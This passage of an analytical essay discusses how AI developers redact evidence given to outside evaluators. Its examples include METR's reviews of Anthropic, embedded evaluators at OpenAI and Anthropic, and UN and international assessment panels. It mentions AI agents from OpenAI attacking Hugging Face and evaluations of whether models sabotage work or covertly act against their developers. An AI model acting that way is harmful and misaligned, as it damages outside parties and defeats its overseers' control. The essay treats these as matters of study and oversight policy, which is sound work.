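The New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the state agreed to bring it closer to California's before then, so its final rules on redaction may differ from those in the table. The European code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the code need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with serious risks.

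California's law, unlike official secrecy, requires a developer that redacts information to describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Readers should then be able to tell whether a redaction protects the public or the developer's profits, although a developer may claim both reasons at once. The European approach is closer to nuclear inspection, since an official body sees the evidence and the public mostly sees conclusions. This works only if the officials have the time and expertise to notice a misleading summary.

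An outside evaluator can also compare the private and public versions. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work. The version that METR (2026) received had five passages that the public one lacked, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went further by stating that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement can't replace the evidence, but unlike with the British committee's asterisks, readers can learn from it whether they are missing anything that would change the conclusions.

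METR has had to develop its own need-to-know policy, which has six levels of confidentiality (METR 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This gives AI companies some of the protection of a security clearance without a government deciding who may take part.

### A trade secret that may also be a hazard

In November 2026 METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from it. METR had studied the question for about 11 weeks. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice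 as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was responsible for much of the change.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group might therefore have interpreted the same material differently, but no other group can examine it.

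Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

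If McCandlish is right, the redacted evidence is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. It is also what a company would want to hide from its competitors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. The hazard argument would also justify hiding almost any discovery that makes AI research more efficient, so evaluators should ask for a more specific justification. For example, METR could report which redactions it would have made itself for safety reasons, so that readers could attribute the rest to commercial reasons.

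METR's access revealed a problem that readers of the public documents couldn't have found. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated how much the research was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

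### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic invited METR to do that study before it made any general promise to outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face, and the public was paying attention. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Later that month, both companies signed an accord at the White House that promised independent outside assessment. All of these commitments are voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

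The Hugging Face investigation showed why a short visit isn't enough. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. This meant relying on the system they were inspecting, or one very like it, to read the files, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

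Anthropic began giving METR access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information, including customer data and some details of how its models work.

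In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four evaluators and gave each a narrower job. The terms vary a lot:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | METR sets its own priorities within the run and access the two have agreed on |
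| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

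Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers what Apollo may write as well as what it may see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to describe such limits essential.

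That right is probably the most valuable part of the agreement, because a refusal that readers know about does OpenAI some harm. But SAGO's experience with China shows that even a public record of refusals may not produce the evidence.

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought talking to employees was important because they could point out what an evaluator was missing. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

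OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. OpenAI is right about the standards, and a pilot with credible evaluators is much better than nothing. But employees don't need permission to talk to colleagues, so these terms fall short of employee-like access.

Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information was involved, which OpenAI would presumably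 regard as confidential.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as big as Accenture may well meet these criteria and still want to keep a valuable partner. In an open letter, a group of evaluators proposed the stricter rule that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company.

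Embedded evaluators also reach only the big companies. Most universities and small firms that release AI tools for designing proteins let anyone use them freely. In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer find almost no safeguards on these tools comparable to those at the big companies. They describe an early program that screens users' requests against a database of potentially harmful targets. The program might stop some misuse, but a complete public copy of the database would be an attention hazard, so outsiders would again need managed access to check it.

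### Two international assessments

Two international groups already assess AI risks from mostly public evidence. The first writes the International AI Safety Report and grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It has 40 members, whose terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

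| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year |
| Military scope | Covers help with weapons, but is not a study of how armed forces use AI | Non-military uses only |
| Confidential company data | No right to it | No right to it |

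The Safety Report could state, for example, that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help beginners make biological weapons. This is important, but it comes from the companies' own announcements. "Couldn't rule out" might mean that a model came close to being dangerous or that the test was too crude to tell, and the companies didn't have to share the underlying results for the report.

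The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more formal authority, but its evidence has the same gap because a General Assembly resolution can't force companies to share information, though they may volunteer it. Its members were to give governments a shared evidence base and record scientific disagreements as well as agreement, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). The panel released that report on 1 July and warned that safeguards couldn't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and a full report is promised for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

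The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. American opposition matters despite the wide margin, because companies based in the United States hold much of the evidence and the US government is best placed to make them share it.

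The United Nations limits the panel's scope to the non-military domain, which probably made it easier for governments to agree. As a result, the panel can examine whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, but not what happens if an air force uses a similar model to interpret missile warnings. The UN panel on nuclear war can't examine this either, because it studies the effects of a war and not its causes.

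Either group could make better use of the embedded evaluators by sending them all the same questions. Each evaluator could report its answer, how confident it was, and whether the company had redacted anything that mattered. The group would then treat the answers like published intelligence. It would need to publish quickly, since a model might be obsolete before an IPCC-style review was over. In addition to its annual report, the UN panel can issue short briefs on particular subjects and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.
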